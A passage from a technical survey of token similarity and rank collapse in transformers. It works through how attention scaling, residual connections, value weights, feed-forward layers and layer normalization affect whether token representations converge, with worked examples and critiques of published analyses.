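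Other analyses arrive at √(log n) or (log n)². A simple case shows how all three can be right. Suppose that one token's score exceeds the scores of the n − 1 others by a gap g. After multiplication by s, it receives half of the attention when

s = log(n − 1) / g

The required scale therefore depends on how the gap changes as the text gets longer.

| Gap between the best score and the rest | Required scale | Growth from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens |
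|---|---|---|
| Grows like √(log n) | √(log n) | 1.4 times |
| Stays the same | log n | 2 times |
| Shrinks like 1/log n | (log n)² | 4 times |

The largest of n independent normal scores is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, which explains the first row of the table. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove a general version. They count how many competing scores lie within each distance of the highest score in a row of attention scores, and derive the critical scale from that count. Below this scale the softmax cannot separate the leading competitors, and above it the attention weights concentrate on very few tokens. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) sorts earlier theories in a way that fits the table, with deterministic scores leading to log n and normally distributed scores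 to √(log n).

Developers already rescale scores, for example in the Qwen language models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model to longer texts. Chen and colleagues present their result as a justification for the rescaling in both. The result concerns a simplified model, so it supports the logarithmic form of the rescaling but does not show how alike the tokens in those systems would become without rescaling.

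## What residual connections, value weights and feed-forward layers change

Besides averaging tokens, a transformer layer applies value weights, residual connections and a feed-forward network. Researchers disagree about how these parts affect the differences between tokens. Wang and colleagues call the loss of differences "inevitable" as a vision transformer gets deeper, and argue that these parts only slow it. Dovonon and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on the weights, and that with some weights the differences outgrow the component that all tokens share.

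### Upper bounds that allow every outcome

Wang and colleagues base their view on three propositions that extend their rate for a single head. Let c be the attention factor in that rate, √(n e^(2α)/(e^(2α) + n − 1)), and let m be the number of heads. Let s be the product of the largest value-weight norm across heads and the largest output-projection norm across heads.

| Parts included | Most that one layer can multiply the differences by |
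|---|---|
| Several heads (Proposition 4) | m s c |
| Heads and residual connection (Proposition 5) | 1 + m s c |
| Heads, residual connection and feed-forward layer (Proposition 6) | σ(1 + m s c) |

Here σ is the feed-forward layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the layer has its own residual connection, 1 + σ replaces σ.

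Wang and colleagues conclude that these parts amplify the shared component and the differences by the same factor. Their propositions do not support this because, like the single-head rate, they limit only the size of the differences, not that of the shared component. An upper limit above 1 on the growth factor also allows the differences to grow, shrink or stay the same.

### One factor for each pair of eigenvalues

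Dovonon and colleagues instead calculate what happens to each part of the signal in a layer with one head and a residual connection, X + AXH, where H is the value-output matrix.

Take a column v that A multiplies by λ_A, and a row w that H multiplies by λ_H, so that Av = λ_A v and wH = λ_H w. If the token matrix is the product vw, every token holds a multiple of w, and the entries of v give the multiples. The layer turns it into

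vw + AvwH = (1 + λ_H λ_A) vw

If A and H each have a full set of eigenvectors, any token matrix is a sum of such pieces. L identical layers multiply each piece by (1 + λ_H λ_A)^L, so the piece whose factor is largest in absolute value eventually dominates. Only pieces with λ_A = 1 are the same for every token.

The two-token matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 0.4 shows both outcomes. With one feature, H is a single number. The factors are 1.5 for the shared component and 1.2 for the other when H is 0.5, and 0.5 and 0.8 when H is −0.5. The table starts from the values 3 and 0 and gives the ratio of the size of the differences to the size of the shared component.

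| Layers | Values, H = 0.5 | Ratio | Values, H = −0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0 | 1 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.2, 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.8, −0.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 17.7, 10.2 | 0.27 | 0.39, −0.59 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 121.5, 103.0 | 0.08 | 0.11, −0.21 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 6,689, 6,574 | 0.009 | 0.012, −0.023 | 3.0 |

With H = 0.5, the gap between the tokens grows from 3 to 115, yet the tokens become alike because their mean grows faster. With H = −0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.03, yet the tokens stay different. The ratio settles at 3 there because that is the ratio of the surviving pattern, (1, −2). Proposition 5 gives the same limit of 1.63 in both cases because it depends on the size of the value weights but not their sign.

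A positive H pulls each token towards the average that attention computes for it. If H is c times the identity matrix, with c positive, the layer takes a weighted average and multiplies it by 1 + c. In that average, the token's old value has a share of 1/(1 + c) and the attention output has a share of c/(1 + c). Herasimchyk and colleagues studied this kind of partial averaging and found that any constant share leads to collapse. A negative H subtracts a blurred copy from the original, which is how photo editors sharpen pictures.

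More negative weights do not always sharpen more. In the two-token example, the differences grow relative to the shared component only when H is between −1.43 and 0. At H = −2, each layer multiplies the shared component by −1 and the differences by 0.2, so the shared component dominates again and changes sign at every layer.

### When the differences win

Theorem 3 of Dovonon and colleagues describes the limit for all three measures of similarity.

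- If one factor with λ_A = 1 dominates, all tokens converge to the same vector up to overall scale. The difference-to-mean ratio tends to 0, the average cosine to 1 and the effective rank to 1.
- If one factor from the smallest eigenvalue of A dominates, the ratio does not tend to 0 and the average cosine does not tend to 1, but the rank still collapses. The tokens become positive and negative multiples of a single vector.
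- If several factors tie and at least one comes from an eigenvalue of A other than 1, the ratio and the cosine again do not converge to those values. The rank can stay above 1 if the tied eigenvalues of A and H each have more than one independent eigenvector.

Rank collapse is therefore the normal result in this model whichever side wins, since exact ties are rare.

Corollary 3 gives a simpler rule. If all the eigenvalues of H are positive, the shared component dominates. If they all lie between −1 and 0, including −1 but not 0, the differences dominate. The proof by Dovonon and colleagues assumes that a positive attention matrix has only real eigenvalues, which is not always true. Three tokens in a ring that each give weight 0.8 to the next token and 0.1 to the other two have the eigenvalues −0.35 ± 0.61i. The rule survives, because for any λ_A smaller than 1 in absolute value

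- if λ_H > 0, then |1 + λ_H λ_A| ≤ 1 + λ_H|λ_A| < 1 + λ_H;
- if −1 ≤ λ_H < 0, then |1 + λ_H λ_A| ≥ 1 − |λ_H||λ_A| > 1 + λ_H.

The rule does not cover an H with eigenvalues of both signs. If the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, the four factors in the two-token example are 1.5, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The largest factor, 1.5, multiplies the shared component, so the token matrix as a whole collapses, although the feature with the negative weight keeps its differences when measured alone.

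The sign matters only because of the residual connection. Without it, the factors are λ_H λ_A, and the largest always has λ_A = 1, so a single-head network without residual connections always collapses (Corollary 2).

These results assume the same attention matrix and weights in every layer, no feed-forward layers or normalization, and infinite depth. Fixed attention is hard to reconcile with growing vectors. At H = 0.5 the vectors eventually grow by half in each layer, which would multiply the dot-product scores by 2.25 and change the attention weights.

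How much of the difference between tokens survives also depends on depth. With H = 0.05, each layer multiplies the shared component by 1.05 and the difference component by 1.02, so the shared component slowly comes to dominate. Relative to the shared component, the difference component keeps 71% of its size after 12 layers and 5.5% after 100. Without the residual connection, it would keep 0.002% after 12 layers. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that a residual connection slows the loss without preventing it when the value weights are positive, but they are wrong to extend this to all weights. Dovonon and colleagues also tried to control complete models through the sign of the eigenvalues, with mixed success.

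### Several heads can subtract one average from another

With several heads, the layer returns X plus the sum of A_h X H_h over the heads. Each attention matrix A_h leaves a constant column unchanged, so a vector x shared by all tokens becomes x(I + H₁ + … + H_m). The differences between tokens don't follow such a simple rule because the attention matrices of different heads generally have different eigenvectors.

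Multi-head attention can act as a high-pass filter by subtracting the output of one low-pass head from that of another. Wang and colleagues write that multi-head attention as a whole can represent only low-pass filters, but two heads give a counterexample. Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 1. One head gives each token weight 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on the other, which yields 2.8 and 1.2. A second head averages them evenly, which yields 2 and 2. If the value-output weights are 1 for the first head and −1 for the second, the heads together return 0.8 and −0.8. This removes the mean and keeps 80% of the difference between the tokens, without a residual connection.

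### Short paths through the network

Dong and colleagues explain the benefit of residual connections by expanding an attention network into paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. Multiplying out all the layers gives one term for every path:

output = sum over paths of (A_L … A₁) X (H₁ … H_L)

The matrices are those of the head that the path uses in each layer, and a skipped layer contributes the identity matrix on both sides. The length l of a path is the number of layers it does not skip. With L layers and m heads per layer, the number of paths of length l is

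L!/(l!(L − l)!) · m^l

Residual connections add shorter paths to a network whose paths would otherwise all have length L. Each path is a single-head network that loses the differences between tokens rapidly as it gets longer, so Dong and colleagues hypothesize that the short paths keep the whole network from collapsing.

Very few paths are short. A network of 12 layers with 12 heads each has about 23 trillion paths. One has length 0, 144 have length 1, and 77% have length 11 or 12. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much each path contributes.

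The two-token example with H = 0.5 shows that a short path alone does not stop tokens from becoming more alike. Over 12 layers, the path of length 0 passes on both the constant piece and the difference piece at full size. All paths together multiply the constant piece by 130 but the difference piece by only 8.9, so relative to the constant piece, the difference piece falls to 7% of its original size.

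Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound for networks with residual connections: for infinitely many choices of weights, the token differences are at least as large at the output as at the input, at any depth. Their example sets all value weights to zero, so each layer returns its input unchanged. This shows that a network with residual connections need not collapse, although the example network does no useful computation. They describe their upper bound for networks with residual connections as vacuously large and leave a tight lower bound as an open problem.

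*Lambda-Skip Connections* gives a lower bound on the differences between token representations when each layer multiplies the residual path by a number λ and then normalizes each token. If λ is large enough, the squared size of these differences after K layers is at least a^K times its initial value, where a must be below λ²/(g + |λ|)² and g bounds the size of the attention and value matrices. With λ = 1 and g = 1, a is below 1/4, so the lower bound after 12 layers is less than a ten-millionth of the initial value. The theorem also requires the initial differences to exceed a threshold that grows exponentially with depth.

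To test the path hypothesis, Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers on three tasks: memorizing random labels for the words of 500 sentences, sorting eight letters, and deciding which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the set. They then computed predictions from random samples of paths, with all paths in a sample having the same length. Predictions from paths of length 1 were correct for more than 80%, 60% and 65% of tokens on the three tasks, respectively, while predictions from long paths were little better than guessing.

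They conclude that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. The test only partly supports this. The attention matrix in a late layer depends on the output of all earlier layers, so even a path of length 1 can depend on many layers of computation. Training also optimized the sum of all paths, so a long path may usefully correct the others even if it predicts poorly by itself.

### What feed-forward layers can and cannot separate

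A feed-forward layer applies the same function to every token, so identical tokens stay identical whatever the weights are. Tokens that differ slightly can move apart if the function is steep. For example, a function that multiplies values near zero by 10 turns 0.01 and −0.01 into 0.1 and −0.1.

In a network without residual connections, feed-forward layers can delay collapse but not prevent it. Dong and colleagues show that the feed-forward layer's Lipschitz constant multiplies the weight bound β in their theorem. Attention roughly cubes small differences, while a feed-forward layer can only multiply them by a limited factor. In the three-token example, the gap after one pass of attention is at most a quarter of the cube of the old gap. A feed-forward layer that stretches gaps tenfold raises that limit to 2.5 times the cube, so any gap below 0.63 still shrinks, and it shrinks faster at each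 pass.

With a residual connection around attention, tokens that are nearly equal each have almost the same vector added to them, so their differences stay about the same size. The feed-forward layer can then widen those differences.

A layer can also shrink the shared component without changing the differences between tokens. If two tokens have the values 10.5 and 9.5, a layer that subtracts 10 from each leaves 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the shared component but keeps the gap of 1. This is another case where part of the transformer affects the two components differently, contrary to the claim of Wang and colleagues.

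Even a linear feed-forward layer can break the sign rule. Suppose H multiplies one feature by 1 and another by −0.5, and the two-token attention matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.4. The factors are 2 and 1.4 for the first feature and 0.5 and 0.8 for the second, so the shared component of the first feature dominates. If a feed-forward layer then multiplies the first feature by 0.1, its factors fall to 0.2 and 0.14. The largest factor is now 0.8, so the differences in the second feature dominate. Dovonon and colleagues leave feed-forward layers out of their theorem because, in general, the eigenvalues of the separate matrices do not determine those of the combined layer.

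In Dong and colleagues' experiment with two points on opposite arcs of a circle, adding either a feed-forward layer or a residual connection stopped the points from converging or drastically slowed their convergence. The residual connection also tended to hold the points in place, which the feed-forward layer did not. However, steep feed-forward layers make a model more sensitive to small changes in its input and can make training harder.

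### Collapse before training

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that with random initial weights, token representations become almost parallel after a moderate number of layers, even with residual connections.

Their model multiplies the output of attention by a number α before adding it to the residual path. They assume that every token attends equally to all n tokens, that feed-forward layers are linear, and that there is no normalization. With their initialization, attention becomes uniform as the number of entries in each query and key goes to infinity, and simulations with vectors of about 512 entries came close to the predictions.

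Under uniform attention, each attention layer adds the same random vector to every token. The differences do not change, while the expected squared length of the mean token grows by a factor of 1 + α². The linear feed-forward layers enlarge both parts equally. For n tokens that start at right angles with equal lengths, the expected correlation between two tokens after L layers is

ρ = ((1 + α²)^L − 1) / (n + (1 + α²)^L − 1)

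The table gives this for 100 tokens, first with α = 1 and then with α = 1/√L, the scaling that Noci and colleagues propose.

| Layers | α = 1 | α = 1/√L |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With the scaling, the correlation stays below 0.02 even at infinite depth, because (1 + 1/L)^L never exceeds e, about 2.72.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Dovonon and colleagues, although they present the theorem as contradicting it. Uniform attention has the eigenvalue 0 for every difference between tokens, so the factor for differences is exactly 1 whatever the value weights are. The shared component therefore dominates whenever H has an eigenvalue for which |1 + λ_H| exceeds 1, and a large random matrix almost always has one. Training can change the weights so that this condition no longer holds.

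Alignment between tokens weakens the training signal for the query and key weights. If all value vectors are equal, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the queries or keys has no effect on the output. Noci and colleagues prove that the gradients of the query and key weights are then exactly zero. For n partly aligned tokens with correlation ρ and normally distributed features, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − ρ)² for the queries and to 1 + ρ(n − 1) for the values. With 100 tokens, raising ρ from 0 to 0.98 makes the query gradient 50 times smaller and the value gradient about 10 times larger.

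This imbalance may help explain why transformers usually need Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent. In a German-to-English translation test with six encoder and six decoder layers, plain gradient descent reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 31.4. Removing normalization and scaling the residual branches by 1/√L raised the score to 32.8. Adding a temperature setting to enlarge the query and key gradients raised it to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 that Adam reached with the original design. Two thirds of the gain came from the temperature setting, so the gradient imbalance seems to have mattered more than branch scaling in this test.

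### How strong the residual path must be

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, dropped the assumption of uniform attention and analysed random networks in the limit of very long inputs. They found a sharp threshold in the spread of attention scores. For T token vectors of standard length at right angles to each other, it lies at a standard deviation of √(2 log T), or 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. Below the threshold, attention is close to uniform and tends to make tokens alike. Above it, each token attends to a few randomly chosen others, so tokens stay different. However, training becomes unstable, and residual connections do not help.

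Below the threshold, their equations give a simple rule if feed-forward layers are left out. Here α multiplies the residual path, not the attention output, and the value weights have standard size. If ρ is the average cosine between tokens, each attention layer does this:

ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes (1 + 1/α²) · ρ/(1 − ρ)

With α = 1, the quantity doubles in every layer, so 60 layers multiply it by about 10¹⁸. With α² = 60, they multiply it by only 2.7. The residual path's required strength therefore grows as the square root of the depth, which agrees with the 1/√L scaling of Noci and colleagues.

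Feed-forward layers also make tokens more alike at initialization. Giorlandino and Goldt use a known formula for random layers that set negative entries to zero. Without biases, such a layer raises the cosine similarity between two tokens from 0 to 0.32, or from 0.5 to 0.61. The steep functions that could separate tokens have to come from training or a different initialization.

The theory closely matched the average cosine in an untrained BERT-style transformer, which has no causal mask. Giorlandino and Goldt also trained 60-layer versions on short children's stories. Models that started with near-uniform attention and a weak residual path failed to learn, as did models that started above the score threshold. Models that started with small query and key weights and a strong residual path learned successfully. With a causal mask, the theory applies only to late tokens, because the first few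 average over too little text.

### Scaling for training as well as initialization

More recent work suggests that a branch scale of 1/√L is too large once training begins. *MuCon* (2026) explains the reasoning behind CompleteP, a 2025 method for choosing training settings that carry over to larger models. If the contributions of L layers are independent and each has scale L^(−p), their total variance is proportional to L^(1−2p), which does not grow with depth if p is at least 1/2. CompleteP uses the larger value p = 1, so each branch has scale 1/L.

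The difference matters when the layers stop acting independently. For 100 layers whose contributions have size 1 before scaling, the totals are:

| Branch scale | Independent directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1/√L | 1 | 10 |
| 1/L | 0.1 | 1 |

Training can make the contributions of many layers point in the same direction, and then only 1/L scaling keeps the size of their sum independent of depth. Experiments in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) support this stronger scaling. In GPT-2-style models, the best learning rate stayed about the same across depths with CompleteP-style scaling, but shifted with a scheme designed for branches that contain a single weight matrix. The paper's explanation is that attention and feed-forward branches contain several matrices in a row, and training changes them together.

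That evidence concerns learning rates rather than token similarity, but the factors of Dovonon and colleagues suggest that it also matters for smoothing. Suppose 100 layers share an attention matrix whose second eigenvalue is 0.4, and λ_H = 1 before scaling. If the branches are scaled by 1/L, the differences between tokens keep 55% of their size relative to the shared component, and this share barely changes in deeper networks. If they are scaled by 1/√L, the differences keep only 0.4%. A scaling that keeps tokens distinct at initialization may therefore fail to do so if training gives the layers similar positive value weights.

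The two scalings also lead to different mathematical limits. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) describes how a very deep residual network with 1/L scaling and slowly changing weights approaches a smooth, deterministic flow. With 1/√L scaling and independent random weights, it approaches a random process. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) proves how quickly untrained networks with feed-forward layers approach such a random limit as depth and width grow together.

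*Homogenized Transformers* (2026) finds that, under suitable scaling, tokens can still cluster and lose rank when the weights are random and change from layer to layer. The formula of Noci and colleagues shows how this can fit with their positive result. If α² is k/L instead of 1/L, the correlation for 100 initially perpendicular tokens tends to (e^k − 1)/(99 + e^k) at infinite depth. Scaling with depth keeps this limit below 1, but the constant k determines how different the tokens remain. The limit is 0.02 for k = 1, 0.60 for k = 5 and above 0.99 for k = 10.

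## What layer normalization changes

The results on value weights and residual connections mostly leave out normalization, which resets the size of every token's vector in each layer. Researchers disagree about whether this can keep token representations from becoming alike.

Layer normalization treats each token separately. If a token vector x has entries with mean m and standard deviation σ, the result is

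γ ⊙ (x − m)/σ + b

Here γ (the gain) and b (the bias) are learned vectors that all tokens share, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Theoretical work usually simplifies this to scaling each token to length 1:

LN(x) = x/‖x‖

Many current language models use RMS normalization, which also doesn't subtract the mean. *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026) points out that, without the gain and a small stabilizing constant, RMS normalization differs from scaling to length 1 only by the constant factor √d.

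Scaling can remove the differences between tokens or enlarge them relative to the tokens' mean. With one feature, the values 3 and 1 both become 1, so their difference disappears. The values 3 and −1 become 1 and −1, so their mean falls from 1 to 0 and only their difference remains.

### Scaling tokens or scaling features

Dong and colleagues argue that layer normalization plays no role in rank collapse. They write normalization as a subtraction followed by right-multiplication by a diagonal matrix. This matrix can be merged into the value-output weights, which leaves an attention network of the same form. Right-multiplication cannot raise a matrix's rank, so they conclude that normalization cannot prevent the collapse.

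Wu and colleagues reply in their 2024 paper on masks that the diagonal matrix is on the wrong side. The rows of X are tokens, so scaling each token multiplies from the left:

X′ = DAXW_V

The diagonal of D holds 1 divided by each token's length. D cannot be merged into W_V, and the rows of DA generally do not sum to 1, so the averaging argument no longer applies. Read literally, Dong and colleagues' formula normalizes each feature across the tokens. Subtracting each column's mean would then remove the component that all tokens share, whereas collapse leaves only that component.

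Dong and colleagues are still right that normalization cannot restore lost rank, because scaling rows by positive numbers leaves the rank unchanged. But attention does not always lose rank at finite depth. A causal attention matrix is always invertible, so if W_V is also invertible, the token matrix keeps its rank in every layer. It can approach rank one only in the limit, and normalization can change that limit.

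### When normalized tokens still converge

Wu and colleagues analyse a single head followed by scaling to length 1, with no residual connection or feed-forward layer. Their Theorem 2 proves that the tokens converge exponentially to a common vector under these conditions:

- Every token may attend to itself, and the query and key weights are bounded.
- The mask lets content travel from every token to every other, possibly over several layers.
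- The value matrix in each layer is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects vectors.
- There are at most d tokens, and their starting vectors are linearly independent.

The differences between tokens after t layers are at most C(1 − nε^(2r))^(t/(2r)), where ε is a lower bound on the allowed attention weights and r is the radius of the mask. The corresponding theorem without normalization requires the assumption that the value weights do not enlarge the tokens without limit. With normalization, this assumption is unnecessary because normalization keeps the tokens, and therefore the scores, bounded.

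The second condition excludes causal masks. Corollary 1 covers them if every pair of starting tokens has a nonnegative cosine similarity. The result then requires only one centre, which is a token whose content can reach all the others, and the rate no longer includes the factor n.

The proof is simplest when there is no mask. An orthogonal value matrix turns all tokens together and leaves the angles between them unchanged. Let φ be the smallest cosine between any two tokens. Before scaling, the dot product of two new tokens is a weighted average of the old dot products. Cases where both tokens draw on the same source contribute a dot product of 1, and their total weight is at least nε². The new dot product is therefore at least

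nε² + (1 − nε²)φ

An average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so scaling it back to length 1 cannot lower a positive dot product. Once all the cosines are positive, each layer therefore multiplies 1 − φ by at most 1 − nε².

### Two tokens that stay apart

Other value matrices can change the angles. Wu and colleagues give an example with two tokens, two features and a causal mask. All attention scores are zero, so the attention matrix A has rows (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The value matrix W_V has rows (1, w) and (0, 1), with w above 1, so it turns a vector (a, b) into (a, b + wa).

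Without normalization, the gap between the tokens after t layers is

(x₂ − x₁)W_Vᵗ / 2ᵗ

The entries of W_Vᵗ grow only in proportion to t, while 2ᵗ doubles in every layer, so the gap vanishes.

With normalization, the first token converges to (0, 1) if its first entry is positive. Suppose it is already there and the second token is (a, b). The second token's new vector then points in the direction (a, b + wa + 1), where the 1 comes from the first token. The direction stays the same if wa = −1, which gives two resting points, (−1/w, −√(1 − 1/w²)) and (−1/w, √(1 − 1/w²)).

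The table uses w = 2. The first token stays at (0, 1), and the second starts at (−1, 0).

| Layers | Second token, no normalization | Gap | Second token, normalized | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | 1.41 | (−1, 0) | 1.41 |
| 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.58 | (−0.71, −0.71) | 1.85 |
| 2 | (−0.25, −0.25) | 1.27 | (−0.53, −0.85) | 1.92 |
| 5 | (−0.03, 0.66) | 0.35 | (−0.50, −0.87) | 1.93 |
| 10 | (−0.001, 0.98) | 0.02 | (−0.50, −0.87) | 1.93 |

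At the resting point, the value matrix adds wa = −1 to the second token's second entry, which cancels the 1 from the first token. The average is then half the token's old vector, and normalization doubles it back to full length. Without normalization, a halves in every layer, so the cancelling term wa shrinks while the first token's contribution stays the same size. Wu and colleagues describe the cancelling term as a repulsion that normalization sustains.

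The lower resting point is stable. For w = 2, each layer multiplies a small deviation from it by 0.13 and one from the upper point by 1.87. About 42% of the starting positions on the circle lead the second token to the lower point, and almost all the others lead it to join the first token at (0, 1).

A residual connection before the normalization slows the approach to the resting points but does not move them. Each layer leaves 71% of a small deviation with the connection and 13% without it. Full layer normalization requires a third feature, because with only two, subtracting the mean and rescaling puts every token at (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

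### Resting states of every rank

Theorem 3 extends the example to more tokens and features. For a causal mask, Wu and colleagues construct weights that give at least 2^k resting states of rank k, for every k from 1 to the smaller of n and d. They also show that a set of inputs with positive measure does not converge to rank one, which means that a randomly drawn input has a positive chance of belonging to this set.

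The construction again sets all attention scores to zero. Its value matrix has ones on the diagonal and w just above it, and w must be at least n for all the ranks to occur together. The theorem therefore proves that normalized attention can avoid collapse, but not that it does so with trained weights.

Wu and colleagues also leave largely unresolved whether the resting states are stable. They prove that some inputs stay away from rank one, but not that these inputs converge to any particular state of higher rank. In their simulations, the higher-rank states were stable in certain directions, but only fairly small regions of inputs led to them.

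The convergence proof also assumes that each token's predecessors have already stopped moving. This assumption is easy to remove for two tokens, but longer sequences need a further argument. With two tokens, the lower resting point strongly attracts nearby vectors, so a second token that starts close to it stays close while the first token finishes approaching (0, 1).

The construction relies on the one-way influence of a causal mask, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether similar states exist when all tokens attend to each other. Two later papers study a related state, in which some tokens equal a vector v and the rest equal −v. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) gives conditions under which this state is stable, and *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) finds in simulations that very few starting positions lead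 to it. The state keeps the tokens different but has rank one, so it does not answer the question. For causal attention, *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) reports stable separate clusters in a continuous-time model with normalized tokens.

### Normalization in BERT

Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, argue that layer normalization can cause smoothing. BERT is a language model without a causal mask that normalizes after each residual addition. Their Theorem 2 says that one BERT layer multiplies the size of the token differences by at most

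v = (1 + s²)(1 + √λ · h · s) / (σ₁σ₂)

Here s is the largest factor by which any weight matrix can stretch a vector, h is the number of heads, and √λ limits how much attention can stretch the differences between tokens. σ₁ and σ₂ are the smallest standard deviations by which the layer's two normalization steps divide a token. They depend on the input and are not the learned gains. If σ₁σ₂ is large enough, v falls below 1 and the differences must shrink.

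The proof puts the scaling on the same wrong side as Dong and colleagues do, but the bound still holds if we leave out the gains. Shortening the longer of two vectors to the length of the shorter one never increases the distance between them. Scaling both to length 1 therefore multiplies the distance by at most 1 divided by the shorter length, and the same reasoning applies to standard deviations.

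Shi and colleagues measured σ₁σ₂ in the last layer of BERT models trained further for three tasks. It was above 1 for every example in a sentence-similarity task and for some examples in a grammar task and a question-answering task. They took values above 1 as a sign of smoothing, reasoning that s is usually small. But even a small s matters, because BERT has 12 heads. With s = 0.1 and λ = 1, σ₁σ₂ would have to exceed 2.2 for v to be below 1. The measurements are compatible with their explanation but do not establish that v was below 1.

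### Negative gains can reverse a layer's effect

The learned gains multiply features, so unlike the scaling of tokens, they multiply the matrix of token representations from the right. Dovonon and colleagues found that the sign of the gains matters when a layer normalizes before attention.

In this layout, the gains apply to attention's input but not to the residual path. Setting every gain to −1 has the same effect as changing the sign of the value-output matrix H. In the earlier two-token example, this turns H = 0.5 into H = −0.5, so the differences dominate instead of the shared component. If normalization comes after the residual addition, the gains also multiply the residual path, so the factors 1.5 and 1.2 become −1.5 and −1.2, and the shared component still dominates. These numbers leave out the scaling of tokens.

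Dovonon and colleagues tested this by applying one smoothing layer and one sharpening layer to an image 128 times, with random gains that were either all positive or all negative. Negative gains reversed both effects when normalization came first. When it came last, the layers behaved as expected, although the sharpening layers tended to be unstable. These reversals could explain why controlling the eigenvalues of H had mixed success in their full models.

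Even positive gains can change the signs of the eigenvalues. For example, let H have rows (−1, 4) and (−1, 3), so both its eigenvalues are 1. Gains of 10 and 1 multiply the first row by 10, and the eigenvalues become −2 and −5. If H is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, the eigenvalues stay positive under any positive gains.

### Before or after the residual addition

Without residual connections, the two layouts are nearly the same network because both alternate attention and normalization, so Wu and colleagues can apply Theorem 2 to both. Once residual connections are added, the placement of normalization determines how much each attention layer can change a token's direction.

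Suppose the tokens are almost aligned and the value weights are the identity matrix, so that attention adds nearly the same unit vector to every token. If normalization comes after the addition (post-norm), each token grows from length 1 to about 2, and normalization then scales it back to 1, which halves the differences between tokens. If normalization comes before attention (pre-norm), the differences keep their size while each token gets longer by about 1 per layer. If all tokens start with length 1, the differences shrink relative to the tokens' length as follows.

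| Layers | Post-norm | Pre-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 7.7% |
| 48 | 0.0000000000004% | 2.0% |
| 100 | about 10⁻²⁸% | 1.0% |

Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, derive this contrast in continuous time and compare six normalization schemes. In all six, a token's direction changes by the same rule, but its speed is divided by a factor that depends on the scheme. This factor is 1 for post-norm and the length of the token's vector for pre-norm. For tokens that start at right angles to each other, one minus their cosine similarity eventually falls like e^(−2t) with post-norm and like 1/t² with pre-norm.

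Peri-norm, which normalizes both the input and the output of attention, also slows convergence to the 1/t² rate. Unlike pre-norm, it moves tokens a long way in the first layers, because the average of many random vectors is short and normalizing the output lengthens it. Karagodin and colleagues therefore favour it. They also list nGPT, which keeps tokens at length 1, among the slow schemes, but their formula gives it an exponential rate when its step size is constant.

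In this model, the placement of layer normalization changes how fast tokens converge, but usually not the outcome. With identity weights, random starting tokens almost surely merge into one cluster under post-norm. They also do so under pre-norm and peri-norm if attention is sharp enough for the number of tokens. The two-token counterexample has the same resting directions under pre-norm as under post-norm. The analysis omits feed-forward layers, and Karagodin and colleagues did not train a model to test it. Token vectors grow in length in proportion to depth with the identity weights used in the analysis, but in proportion to the square root of depth with random weights.

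Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, analyse causal networks with random weights. They approximate attention by an equal average of each token and those before it. For long sequences, their formula implies that one attention layer multiplies the squared ratio of the token vectors' shared component to their differences by about 1 + s, where s measures attention's strength relative to the residual path. With their standard initialization, s is 1/9 in every post-norm layer, so 48 layers multiply the squared ratio by 157. In pre-norm, s falls as the token vectors grow. If the shared component already makes up most of each vector's size, 48 pre-norm layers multiply the squared ratio by only about 6.

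Subtracting the even average from the attention matrices of an untrained 48-layer model removed most of the growth in similarity, which supports averaging as the cause. Everett finds a similar contrast in networks of feed-forward blocks, where the rank of the gradients collapses with depth under post-norm but levels off under pre-norm.

Post-norm also makes a collapse harder to reverse during training. During backpropagation, the normalization step divides the gradient by the length the token's vector had before normalization. This division affects the whole gradient under post-norm, but only the part that passes through the attention or feed-forward branch under pre-norm. In a collapsing post-norm run, token lengths before normalization grew sharply, and the gradient reaching the early layers fell by orders of magnitude.

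Whether a post-norm model collapsed depended on the learning rate. The 48-layer model trained stably for 40,000 steps at a rate of 0.0006 but collapsed after about 2,600 steps at 0.0008. In collapsed runs with higher learning rates, the loss stayed close to that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Wang, Han and colleagues do not explain what triggers the collapse at a particular step.

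## Groups of similar tokens before full agreement

A line of mathematical work that began in 2023 studies how tokens move as depth increases. Limit theorems describe only where tokens end up, and one-step bounds describe only how far a single layer can pull them together. The newer work models tokens as points moving on a sphere, with depth as time. In the simplest version of this model, the tokens eventually meet at one point. When attention is sharp, however, they first gather into separate groups, which can persist for more layers than any realistic model has.

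### Tokens as points on a sphere

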